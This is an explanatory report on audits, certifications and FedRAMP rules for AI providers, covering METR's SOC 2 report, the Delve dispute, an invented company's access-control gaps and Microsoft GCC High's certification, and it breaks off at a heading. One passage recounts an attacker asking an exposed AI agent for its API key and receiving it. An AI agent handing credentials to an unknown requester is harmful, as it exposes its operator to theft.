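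Random sampling is even worse at finding one dangerous exception. If 599 of the 600 grants are proper and the other lets a contractor change who can decrypt the model weights, a random sample of 25 has about a 4% chance of including that grant. An attacker who took over the contractor's account could copy the model, even though an error rate of one in 600 would be excellent for most office procedures.

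Good auditors don't rely only on random samples. They can examine every account with administrator rights if there are few enough, and they test overlapping controls, such as the approval of each grant and the later review of everyone who has access. A careful quarterly review might well catch the contractor. Automated checks like those in FedRAMP 20x can also query every account in a system, which removes the sampling problem for anything a query can detect. A query can confirm that somebody approved the contractor's access, but it can't easily show whether the approver understood what he was approving.

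A customer with the full SOC 2 report can see how the auditor tested each control, and can ask how many instances the auditor examined if the report doesn't include the number. A SOC 3 summary or a website badge contains no test details she could use in a calculation.

### Suppliers, customers and the months since

METR rents its servers from AWS, which the auditor did not examine. In this arrangement, called a carve-out, the report names the supplier, lists what the supplier is expected to do, and excludes the supplier's controls from the examination. Under the less common inclusive method, the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls. The opinion on METR therefore has a second condition, that AWS did what was expected of it.

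The report assigns AWS only two tasks, guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. That list seems too short, because METR also uses AWS products to manage permissions, keep logs and store data, and a serious flaw in any of them could undermine METR's own controls. METR reads AWS's SOC 2 report every year. A customer who wants to check AWS's controls as well as METR's would also have to get the AWS report and see whether it covers each AWS service METR uses.

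OpenAI also runs its products on other companies' clouds, so its customers should look for carve-outs in the same way. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says only that the infrastructure "runs on trusted cloud providers".

A SOC 2 report can also list complementary user entity controls, which are the controls the customer is responsible for. METR says it needs none, which makes sense because only its own staff operate the platform. A company that sells a hosted model, by contrast, relies on its customers for some controls. Suppose an insurer connects ChatGPT Enterprise to its own login system and forgets to disable a claims handler's account when she leaves. She can still log in and read policyholders' files, even though OpenAI's controls all worked as described. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a third-party guide, lists what Anthropic's certifications don't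 cover when a company builds applications on Claude: the company's own software, data pipelines, user logins, logging and checks on the model's output.

Reports also go out of date. OpenAI's latest period ended on 30 June 2026, so a customer who reads the report in November has no auditor's opinion on the past five months. Companies commonly fill such a gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that, as far as it knows, the controls have not changed significantly since the period ended. The auditor does not write the letter or test its claims, even if the company sends it with the auditor's report.

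In METR's report, management similarly wrote in its own description that no significant incidents had affected the platform's services since 1 August. Attackers got into a METR researcher's server three months after management signed the report.

METR (2026) described that attack and a second one in a post at the end of August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The researcher had put the server on the internet behind a Google login, but AI had written most of the application, and it contained a flaw that silently switched the login off. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key, and received it. The attacker used the key for three weeks to run public models, consuming about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use models heavily, and because the developer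 had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

The audit almost certainly did not cover that server, which held a key belonging to METR. The system description excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts, and a researcher's personal server is further from the production platform than either. METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information, which is some evidence that keeping sensitive credentials away from most researchers worked. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on equipment it doesn't control.

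The other incident was closer to the audited platform. In May, while attackers were probing METR's public systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug made unpublished results accessible, and the database contained some sensitive data that should not have been there. An outside researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

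METR's SOC 2 report includes a control that requires staff to test, review and approve changes before they go live. A Type II auditor would test this control by selecting some changes and checking for approval records. A change containing this bug could have passed that check, because a reviewer can miss the bug and still record an approval. METR also hired an outside security firm to attack its systems, and that kind of test is more likely to find such a mistake.

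### ISO certificates and management systems

The ISO credentials on the two companies' lists are certificates, and they cover something different from SOC 2 reports. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, the procedures a company uses to identify its security risks, decide what to do about them, assign responsibility and check its own work. ISO writes the standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates.

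The standard lists 93 controls. A company decides which ones it needs and records its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. OpenAI lists its statement among the documents on its portal. It accurately describes its certificate as documenting that its management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu conforms to the standard. OpenAI has also had its controls checked against two related standards, one for cloud services and one for personal data in the cloud, and holds a certificate for its privacy management system.

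Suppose a developer wants to let 200 researchers copy model weights to a cluster with weaker protection. Under ISO 27001, the developer has to assess the risk, have the responsible person accept or reduce it, and review the decision later. If it follows these steps properly and accepts the risk, a certification auditor may find that the management system conforms to the standard. The auditor could object to a careless assessment or a missing safeguard that the company had committed to. But the standard sets no limit on the number of researchers, and a customer can't learn from the certificate that the cluster exists.

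ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, and keep improving how it manages those effects. OpenAI says its AI management system covers consumer and business products as well as models. As described, that scope is wider than that of its SOC 2 report because it includes the ChatGPT plans for individuals.

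Even under the wider scope, auditors don't examine each product's answers. They might check that the developer assesses whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, that a named person approves the result, and that staff follow up on the problems they find. A developer could pass all these checks while its model still gives dangerous instructions in an unusual conversation that nobody tested. The certificate would remain valid because it doesn't cover the model's outputs.

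Anthropic has written that accredited certifications such as ISO 42001 "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". This is fair if "risk frameworks" means the company's procedures for managing risk, but the certifications do not confirm Anthropic's judgements about how dangerous its models are.

An ISO certificate is easier to see than a SOC 2 report because companies can publish it, as OpenAI has, but it contains less detail. A SOC 2 Type II report describes individual controls and the results of testing them, whereas an ISO certificate mainly states that the system conforms to the standard and what its scope is. The ISO auditor's detailed findings normally stay with the company. The SOC 2 report is therefore the better source for a customer who wants to know how quickly OpenAI closes the accounts of people who leave, while the certificate is a reasonable place to start checking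 whether OpenAI regularly reviews its own security.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The company under audit hires and pays the auditor and controls much of what the auditor examines. METR's report, for example, states that METR was responsible for preparing the description, selecting the criteria, stating the controls and identifying the risks. The auditor gives an opinion on the result.

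Auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they audit pay them. A strict auditor takes up the client's time and may produce an embarrassing list of exceptions, and the client can hire another firm next year. A lenient firm is also less likely than usual to lose the trust of the people who rely on its opinions. Those people see the reports under confidentiality terms, if at all, and many only check that a report exists, so they can't easily compare auditors' work. A company whose customers only check for a report therefore has little reason to choose a strict auditor.

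Professional rules discourage this. The AICPA's attestation standards require the auditor to be independent of the client and to gather enough evidence to support its opinion, and a firm that ignores them can lose its licence. Under the AICPA's peer review programme, another accounting firm examines a selection of each firm's work, normally every three years, and the selection should include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. An auditor that invented test results would therefore be risking its whole business. But these checks are limited, because the firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, who sees only a few of its files. A public body also inspects the firms that audit listed American companies' accounts, but there is no equivalent for SOC 2 work.

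ISO certification has a different check, the accreditation of certification bodies. The ANSI National Accreditation Board examines whether these bodies are competent and impartial, and it accredits Schellman, the firm that issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. The client still pays the certification body, but a third party supervises the work.

Delve is a start-up that comes between clients and their auditors, with software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer on Substack accused it of producing fraudulent reports and fabricating evidence for hundreds of customers, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal*. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer compared allegedly leaked reports and found that they all used the same words to describe how effective a certain security procedure was.

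Delve disputed the accusations on 20 March. According to TechInformed, it said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It also said that its templates were only starting points for customers to revise, and that reports from companies using the same controls would naturally overlap. Four days later, it offered customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests.

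Delve's point about overlap is partly right. METR's report describes an examination of controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which makes no sense for a single day and is presumably left over from a Type II template. Shared wording of this kind is normal and harmless in itself. Even the results of honest tests often repeat the same short phrase, because there are few ways to say that a test found no exceptions. Still, the same wording in many reports is a reason to look further. A peer reviewer can settle the matter by checking whether each auditor has records of the people it questioned, the samples it selected and the documents it inspected. Customers don't normally see those records.

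The dispute also affected LiteLLM, whose gateway software lets a company send requests to many AI model providers. The software handles prompts and may hold the keys to the company's accounts. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, according to TechInformed, and four days later LiteLLM announced that it would seek both credentials again. The announcement did not mention Delve. LiteLLM switched to Vanta, another compliance software company, which METR also uses. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced the result. Even if a new audit properly tests LiteLLM's current controls, it doesn't show customers whether anyone properly tested the controls they relied on before.

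## FedRAMP Class A: a private report accepted by a government programme

A company with a SOC 2 Type II report can use it to enter FedRAMP. On 3 August 2026, FedRAMP (2026) opened applications for Class A, its entry-level certification, to providers whose only outside examination is a SOC 2 audit. The provider also describes how it follows about two dozen FedRAMP rules, and agencies can then try the service on low-risk work.

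### How FedRAMP came to accept SOC 2

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, asked for this in M-24-15, the memorandum that FedRAMP works under. OMB said that reassessing a product that already holds another certification "unnecessarily slows" government adoption of cloud services. It told FedRAMP to set criteria for accepting outside frameworks and to create temporary authorisations for agencies to pilot new services. In April 2025, FedRAMP staff told a public working group that its discussions had "revealed strong support" for using commercial frameworks, MeriTalk reported.

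FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*, a request for comment that opened on 13 January 2026, explains the problem with an example. A provider sells an agency 500 licences at $10 a month each, which brings in $60,000 a year. The profit would cover only a fraction of one security engineer's salary, so the provider has little reason to seek certification. The agency won't spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing a tool that few of its staff will use. C1Secure's lowest estimate for certification under the old process, $250,000, is more than four years of revenue from that sale.

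FedRAMP proposed to accept six kinds of outside assessment, including ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. The provider would write short notes on 13 KSIs (the security outcomes used in 20x) and link each note to the relevant part of the outside report. If the report didn't clearly cover a KSI, the provider would have to write a new answer and mark it as not independently audited.

FedRAMP narrowed the plan after public comment. *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), published on 3 March, made SOC 2 Type II the test case because agencies already relied on it more than any other outside framework when they authorised pilots. FedRAMP acknowledged commenters' concerns about the "quality and reliability" of SOC 2 audits. This was about two weeks before Delve publicly disputed the accusations of fabricated reports. FedRAMP went ahead because it expected agencies to use Class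 A only for pilots with low or negligible risk. It also ruled out reciprocity, meaning that a SOC 2 report would not count towards Class B, C or D.

The final rules, published in June, accept SOC 2 Type II, an assessment under FedRAMP's older Rev5 route, or one from GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments. They also reduce the 13 KSIs to seven. Four of the original 13 concerned FedRAMP's own procedures, such as maintaining a security inbox, and became ordinary rules. FedRAMP added an indicator on automated account management, which matters when staff leave. It left out the one on how programs and services prove their identity. That is a loss for anyone assessing a model host, since the attacker who ran up METR's $600,000 bill got in by asking an AI agent for its key.

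FedRAMP has given two deadlines for moving up from Class A. In March it gave providers two years from their marketplace listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class. By the end of July it was telling them they had 12 months from their first federal customer to begin the move. Both limits may apply, but a provider planning its budget would benefit from checking with FedRAMP.

### What the provider hands over

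The provider must have completed the outside assessment within the past 12 months. For SOC 2, FedRAMP requires the complete report, not just a public summary or badge. The provider also submits any bridge letter covering the months since the audit period, "verified audit engagement documentation", an estimated schedule for the next report, and any supplementary evidence. The engagement documents presumably show that a real auditor agreed to do the work, a sensible precaution given the complaints about SOC 2.

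If the twelve months run from when the auditor finishes, a provider could use a report on events much more than a year old. Suppose an auditor examines January to December 2025 and signs the report in February 2026. The provider could still use it in January 2027, when the oldest events in it would be two years old and only management's bridge letter would cover 2026.

The list of additional mandatory rules has 24 entries. Fractional CISO's *FedRAMP Class A* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, gives the total as 23 because FedRAMP added one at the end of October, after noticing that it had left out the rule on how to document KSIs.

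Seventeen of the 24 requirements are mostly about giving agencies and FedRAMP reliable information. The provider must define its assessment scope, put the package in the required machine-readable format, and publish basic facts about the service. It must keep its certification documents in an online "trust center" and tell FedRAMP within five business days if it refuses an agency access to them. It must also answer FedRAMP's emergency messages, look for vulnerabilities continually, and send agencies a report every three months. After an incident that affects federal data, it must send a final report within three business days of recovery. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) only recommends earlier notice at this class, so an agency that wants to hear about a break-in while it is happening should put that in its contract.

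The other seven are KSIs.

| KSI | Outcome | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logging changes | The provider logs and monitors changes to the service | Which changes somebody looks into |
| Restricting network traffic | It keeps reviewing whether its machines limit incoming and outgoing traffic | How tight the limits are |
| Reviewing all training | It keeps reviewing whether security training works, including training for high-risk roles | How to tell whether training works |
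| Automating account management | It uses automation to manage accounts, roles and groups securely | How soon an account must close |
| Adopting passwordless methods | Users log in without passwords where feasible, and otherwise with strong passwords and phishing-resistant multi-factor login | What is feasible |
| Reviewing incident response procedures | It keeps reviewing whether its written procedures work | How to test them |
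| Securing information | It encrypts information or otherwise protects it from unwanted access or change | Which protection to use where |

The last column reflects a deliberate choice. *Time for a Change* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes providers as largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. The provider must "address" each KSI, which is weaker than meeting it. Under the documentation rule, a provider that has no measures for a KSI can explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers. A package can therefore be complete even if the provider has no measures for some KSIs, so a reader has to read the answers as well as check that they exist.

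FedRAMP asks the provider to explain what it does and link to the evidence, with enough detail that a reviewer needn't search the audit report. Citing the SOC 2 report alone is usually not acceptable. The explanations save reviewers time, but they also mean that reviewers may read the provider's paraphrase and never open the auditor's test results.

FedRAMP does not require an assessor it recognises to check any of this. A Class A provider may choose to have one verify the package before submission, carry out a fresh assessment within the three months before the application, or assess the service every year. The provider's only yearly obligation is to keep meeting the expectations of the outside framework. FedRAMP still reviews the application, but until the provider moves to a higher class, the SOC 2 auditor may be the only outsider who has examined its systems.

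### Two departures at an invented company

Northmoor is an invented company that hosts a frontier model on rented servers. Under its policy, only named staff may administer the inference servers, and anyone who leaves the company loses this access within a day. The policy matters to customers because an administrator may be able to read their prompts and perhaps copy the model weights.

Northmoor applies for Class A on Monday 2 November 2026, with a SOC 2 Type II report covering July 2025 to June 2026. Two administrators have left since that period ended. Dana, an employee, resigned at 5 p.m. on a Friday in September, and Northmoor closed her account at 4 p.m. the following Monday. Luis, a contractor, finished on 16 October, and his manager had his main account closed that afternoon. But during an outage in August, a colleague had created a second account for Luis directly on four inference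 servers, and everyone has forgotten it.

The SOC 2 auditor tested a control that Northmoor had written as "within one business day", sampled leavers from the personnel department's list and found no exceptions. This is useful evidence because someone outside the company checked records of real departures. But Dana kept her access for 71 hours, and her departure would have passed the same test because the weekend doesn't count. Contractors aren't on the personnel list, so the auditor could not have selected someone like Luis. The auditor had no reason to look for the forgotten account, which didn't exist until August.

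For the KSI on account management, Northmoor describes a script that compares the personnel list with the accounts in the central login system every night and raises an alarm if someone who has left still has an account. The script is better than a sample because it checks every employee, but it uses the same list as the auditor, so it also misses contractors. It does not check accounts that exist only on a server.

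Two other KSIs could help. If Northmoor logs changes on the inference servers, the log will show that a colleague created the account in August, but somebody still has to notice the entry. Northmoor's network limits may help more. If the servers accept administrators' connections only through a gateway that requires the central login, Luis can't reach his forgotten account from home. Encryption helps less because the server has to decrypt the prompts and weights to use them.

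The seven mandatory KSIs don't include the one on least privilege, which would test whether the right people are on the list of named staff. If Northmoor had named 60 administrators when eight would do, it could close every leaver's account on time and still expose its customers to 52 unnecessary people. The mandatory KSIs would not require it to justify them.

Northmoor must also confirm, within the seven days before it applies, that the package describes the current service. On 29 October, its security team reruns the script and finds that every employee on the leavers' list has lost central access. The rerun updates the evidence by four months, which the SOC 2 report cannot do. However, the team is checking its own work with its own script, which still can't find Luis's account.

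Northmoor is responsible for any mistake in the package. Maynard (2026), in *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process*, reminds companies that failing to comply can also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the law the US government uses against contractors who cheat it. This gives Northmoor a good reason not to lie, but it helps much less with an account that Northmoor doesn't know exists.

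An agency then decides whether to issue an ATO. FedRAMP advised agencies in RFC-0022 to read the full outside report first. A careful official would notice the words "one business day" and the four months since the audit, and might allow Northmoor's model for drafting public notices but not for case files. She could also make the ATO conditional on Northmoor moving to a higher class if the agency wants to continue after the pilot, as FedRAMP encourages. Her signature shows that the agency has accepted the risk, but the agency gets no further evidence about who can log in to the servers unless she asks for it.

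She can ask Northmoor to list every account on the inference servers and name its owner. That would probably expose the forgotten account in an afternoon. But in a May 2026 draft of *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), FedRAMP told agencies not to ask for vulnerability information beyond what the rules require unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. A list of accounts may not count as vulnerability information, but a cautious official could easily decide not to ask for it.

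The agency's settings protect it against former staff, as long as it closes their accounts. These settings don't restrict Northmoor's administrators, but the agency can reduce the data those administrators could find, for example by turning off the storage of past conversations if Northmoor offers that choice.

After all this, nobody has shown that the named staff are the only people who can administer the servers, or that departing staff have always lost access within a day. The company that rents the servers to Northmoor has administrators too, and Northmoor's auditor probably excluded them from the report. Closing an account can't recover anything the person copied before leaving. An agency that wants assurance about the weights would need to know what Northmoor's administrators can download and how such a download would be detected.

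### What moving to Class C adds

Northmoor would have to commission a new assessment for Class C, because the SOC 2 report that qualified it for Class A would not count, even if the auditor had done excellent work.

The new assessment would cover the KSIs that Class A leaves out, including least privilege and "just-in-time" access, which means that an administrator has no permanent rights over a server and must request temporary rights for a particular job. FedRAMP applies this KSI to programs' accounts as well as people's. If Northmoor really worked this way, Dana's 71 hours would matter much less, because she would have had no standing access to remove. A forgotten account like Luis's could survive if it bypassed the system that grants temporary access, so somebody would still have to search the servers themselves for accounts.

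Northmoor would also have to publish results to agencies. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) makes historical measurements optional at Class A. At Class C, the provider supplies a summary of the past 30 days, a summary of up to a year, and all available daily data for up to a year. An official could find the 71-hour case if Northmoor recorded the hours between each departure and the closing of the account, but would see a pass if it recorded only whether it had met its own target of one business day.

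The assessor's role is probably the most valuable addition. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a Class C assessor to confirm that the provider's actual measures match the documented ones. Schellman, the firm that issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, also assesses FedRAMP providers. It describes assessors reviewing scripts and code live instead of requesting evidence in advance. An assessor who opened Northmoor's script would see that it reads the personnel list, and could ask what happens to contractors. Schellman says most providers have only partly automated their checks, so assessors must also document where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

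From Class B upwards, FedRAMP also requires providers to check the parts of a service that aren't machines, which should include written procedures. At Northmoor, one of these procedures requires a manager to report that a contractor has finished. It worked for Luis's main account only because his manager remembered to follow it.

The assessor gives Northmoor a summary of the results, including any failures and disputes, and Northmoor puts it in the package. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report, because the provider records the detailed findings in its own security record. This keeps everything in one place, but it also means the provider compiles the document agencies use to learn about its failures. An agency that doubts the account could ask to speak to the assessor.

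### When a second examination helps

Northmoor's SOC 2 auditor and its nightly script both depended on the same personnel list. The hypothetical numbers that follow illustrate roughly how much this kind of overlap matters. The real rates would be hard to measure, since nobody can count the defects that every examiner missed.

Suppose each examination misses a given defect 30% of the time. If two examinations are independent, the chance that both miss it is

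0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

Now suppose that the second examiner reuses the first examiner's evidence in 80% of cases, and then repeats any miss. In the other 20% he gathers his own evidence and misses the defect 30% of the time. The chance that both miss it is

0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258, or 25.8%.

An independent second examination reduces the miss rate by 21 percentage points, while the one that mostly reuses evidence reduces it by 4.2. If the second examiner reuses evidence in a fraction *r* of cases, the chance that both examiners miss is 0.09 + 0.21*r*, so reusing evidence in 80% of cases loses 80% of the benefit.

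Adding more examinations of the same kind is a poor way to make up for this. If each later examiner also reuses evidence in a random 80% of cases, it takes nine examinations to beat two independent ones. If they all reuse evidence in the same 80% of cases, the miss rate never falls below 24%, however many examiners there are. Northmoor is closer to the second situation, because everyone who checks for leavers starts from a list that omits contractors.

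Even examiners who share no evidence may not be independent, because some defects are hard for anyone to find. Suppose each examiner misses 10% of easy defects and 50% of hard ones, and half of all defects are hard. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two examiners both miss a defect 13% of the time (half of 1% plus half of 25%), not the 9% expected if their misses were independent. An undocumented account on a server is a hard defect for anyone who begins with documents. Hiring a second firm to read the same documents would help less than having one person log in to the servers and list the accounts.

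The calculation assumes that the defect existed when both examiners looked. Luis's forgotten account appeared in August, after the audit period, so the SOC 2 auditor could not have caught it. For defects that arise after that period, Northmoor's own check in the week before it applies may be the only examination. That check is useful even though it isn't independent, and it would be much more useful if Northmoor began with the servers.

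### For and against reusing private reports

Class A can spare providers the cost of a second audit. Those that sell to banks have often already paid for a SOC 2 audit, and having someone else examine the same access reviews may reveal little new. FedRAMP can also review a short package faster than a full assessment.

Lower costs should bring in more companies. FedRAMP received nearly 30 listing forms across all the 20x classes in the first month under the new rules, which is too few to show that the rule has opened the market. The rule could matter for hosted models, because without it agencies may have to choose among the few developers that can afford a full assessment.

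Agencies were also already running their own pilots outside the FedRAMP process, often relying on a SOC 2 report. In those cases, each agency asked for the report, read as much of it as it had time for, and shared nothing with the others. Class A replaces that arrangement rather than a thorough government assessment, so its common package, defined scope and quarterly reports are clear improvements, even if no new assessor visits the company.

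The objections are mostly to treating the SOC 2 report and the FedRAMP certificate as separate evidence, because both may rest on the same description of the system. If Northmoor's staff omitted the forgotten way into its servers from the description they wrote for the SOC 2 auditor, they will probably omit it from the FedRAMP package too, since the easiest way to write the package is to adapt that description.

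The same firm may also do both the SOC 2 audit and the FedRAMP assessment. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell the two services. A firm that knows a client can work faster and may remember where the weak points were last year. It may also accept an explanation because it accepted it before, and any serious defect it found would raise the question of why its own SOC 2 report had missed it. This matters most when a provider moves up to Class C and hires its existing auditor. FedRAMP lets assessors advise providers during an assessment only if this is unlikely to compromise their objectivity, but a long commercial relationship can compromise it even if the assessor gives no advice.

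The scopes may not match either. A company chooses which products its SOC 2 report covers, but its FedRAMP scope has to cover the systems that handle federal data. Suppose Northmoor's auditor examined only its API, but the agency wants Northmoor's new coding agent, which runs on different servers. Northmoor would have to include those servers in its FedRAMP scope, but no outsider would have tested them. A good FedRAMP package would make this gap obvious. Otherwise, the reader would have to find it by comparing the system description in the SOC 2 report with the package's list of services, line by line.

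A report with the right scope may still not suit the reader's purpose. *The Usage of SOC Reports* (2021), by the accounting firm EY, explains that an agency can use FedRAMP testing to oversee its suppliers, but the auditors of its financial statements cannot directly rely on it. Those auditors need to know whether particular controls kept the accounts accurate. An agency considering Northmoor has a similar problem when it reads a SOC 2 report that shows employee paperwork was completed on time but doesn't cover who can copy the weights.

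FedRAMP has answered some of these objections by limiting what Class A is for. It suggests extra safeguards if an agency uses a Class A service for anything beyond a pilot, and it gives no credit for the SOC 2 report at higher classes. That seems a reasonable arrangement for a trial on public documents, but it becomes a bad one if the trial turns into everyday use with confidential files before an assessor has looked at the service. The deadlines for moving to a higher class are meant to prevent this, but they allow at least a year.

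Private buyers are also less likely to see these limits. In RFC-0022, FedRAMP advised everyone except an agency's authorising official to treat such a service as if it had no FedRAMP authorisation. Yet A-LIGN's *Already Have a SOC 2?* promotes Class A to providers as a "market visibility play". A bank that sees a FedRAMP listing beside a SOC 2 badge could easily assume that two outside bodies had examined the servers. At Northmoor, FedRAMP only read the package, and the SOC 2 auditor did all the testing. The bank should ask for the auditor's report and check when the tests took place, which products they covered, and whether anyone listed the accounts on the machines that run the model.

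## Microsoft GCC High: a certification given on incomplete evidence

FedRAMP can also certify a service on thin evidence after a very long review. On 26 December 2024 it certified Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) at the High level, after receiving the package in April 2020. The last team to review GCC High had worked through only two of its many services and wrote in its summary: "There is a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

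GCC High is a version of Office 365, Microsoft's email and office software, for agencies and defence contractors that handle sensitive information. The Justice and Energy departments use it, as do companies such as Boeing. Dudley and Burke (2026) reconstructed the review for the news organisation ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. They drew on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some spoke anonymously, and readers have to trust the reporters' selection from the documents. But Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute and disagrees mainly about whose fault it was.

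### Three years of asking for a diagram

The Justice Department was the first agency to authorise GCC High. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the service, the department did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved it. FedRAMP's review should then have been quick, but FedRAMP was checking new packages more closely because the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, had found that some agency reviews were poor.

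Its reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and show where machines encrypt and decrypt it. A good diagram would reveal gaps that a written description can leave out. For example, a gateway might decrypt an incoming email to scan it for viruses, then pass it to a mailbox server without encrypting it again. The provider could truthfully write that it encrypts email arriving from the internet, even though an intruder on the internal network could read it.

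Microsoft said that drawing this for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happen. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer told ProPublica. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

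Microsoft may have been unable to draw the diagrams. Two people who helped build its cloud services said its own engineers had struggled to map the services, and people familiar with the technology blamed decades-old code. If Microsoft couldn't draw the diagrams, their absence is more worrying, because a company that can't trace its data can't easily know that the data is encrypted at every step.

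In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. That summer, Chinese state hackers had stolen emails from the commerce secretary and other officials through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already certified. Conrad wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on GCC High and held 18 technical sessions. That equals 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, over a review that lasted three and a half years, so most of that time was spent waiting.

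### Why FedRAMP certified it anyway

Agencies could use GCC High under their own authorizations to operate (ATOs) while FedRAMP reviewed it. FedRAMP's marketplace advertised the service by listing it as "in process", and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. The Pentagon also required its contractors' cloud services to meet those standards. Microsoft told customers that its completed audits were enough for it to advertise "FedRAMP High 'Equivalency'". As the review dragged on, contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

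Microsoft and the Justice Department met with FedRAMP in December 2023. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him. She had a stake in the outcome because, without a certificate, she would be the official responsible if hackers got in. Her department also had practical reasons to support GCC High, since removing it would be expensive and difficult, and the department considered it better than its old data centres. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says this had "absolutely no connection" to the decisions about GCC High.

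Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team put aside the argument about diagrams and examined other evidence for Exchange Online and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. It found "fundamental" problems, including with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. But it wrote that refusing certification "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and judged certification with continued oversight a "better value".

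Dependence on a service can reverse an agency's decision about it without any new evidence. Suppose a breach would cost the agency $100 million. Before the agency adopts the service, choosing an alternative would cost $2 million, so it should refuse if the service adds more than a 2% chance of a breach. Once its staff depend on the service, leaving would cost $10 million, and the threshold rises to 10%. If the added risk is 5%, the agency should refuse the service before adopting it but approve it afterward. GCC High's reviewers couldn't estimate the risk at all. One told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns."

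The number of agencies matters less than it seems, because the cost of leaving and what they could lose by staying both rise in proportion to it. FedRAMP might have found a compromise, such as letting existing customers stay while discouraging new ones until Microsoft produced the missing documents. That would at least have stopped the cost of refusing certification from growing.

Microsoft paid the assessors, and FedRAMP knew this could make them reluctant to criticise the company openly, so it encouraged them to pass on doubts privately. According to a former reviewer, two firms that assessed GCC High, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective action plan, which can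 lead to loss of accreditation, because it wanted the firm to press Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.

If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP learned from private feedback about a problem that wasn't in the official assessment. Giving the feedback privately also let the assessor keep recommending the service in writing, where everyone else would read it.

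### Microsoft's defence, and FedRAMP's

Microsoft's best argument is that FedRAMP never set a clear standard for the diagrams. Bergin called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" in which something was always missing. The company says it found other ways to supply the information, and that its systems are complex because it has to modernise them while supporting millions of customers. The complaint about unclear standards is fair for the early requests but weaker for those made after FedRAMP supplied a template, and it doesn't rebut the second team's findings about vulnerabilities.

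Bergin also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should have raised any doubts about Kratos's work with Kratos. That seems right about who was responsible. But Kratos, the Justice Department and FedRAMP all needed Microsoft to explain how its systems worked, so their approvals were not independent of one another.

Paul Lorimer, the Microsoft executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, responded on the day the investigation appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting "flawed" and described a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. He wrote that assessors audit GCC High every year, that Microsoft monitors it continuously, and that repeated exchanges with reviewers are normal for such a large service. Agencies' chief information officers can get the complete package through FedRAMP. The claim of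 an "exhaustive" review is hard to reconcile with a final team that got through two services, unless it refers to all the reviews combined.

Certification came with conditions for continued government oversight. Lorimer says these included plans of action and milestones, which list known weaknesses and set dates for fixing them. Microsoft says it has met the conditions and kept within FedRAMP's performance limits. That counts in its favour, and ProPublica doesn't report any theft of data from GCC High. But an action plan covers only known weaknesses, and the reviewers were most worried about what they hadn't been able to see. Microsoft also says FedRAMP never sent it the final team's critical findings. If so, FedRAMP missed an obvious chance to get those problems fixed.

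The GSA declined to discuss GCC High but said that FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest if they behave professionally. It also said that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. By ProPublica's account, GCC High did not meet even this narrower standard, because the final team wrote that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

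### How the doubt disappeared from view

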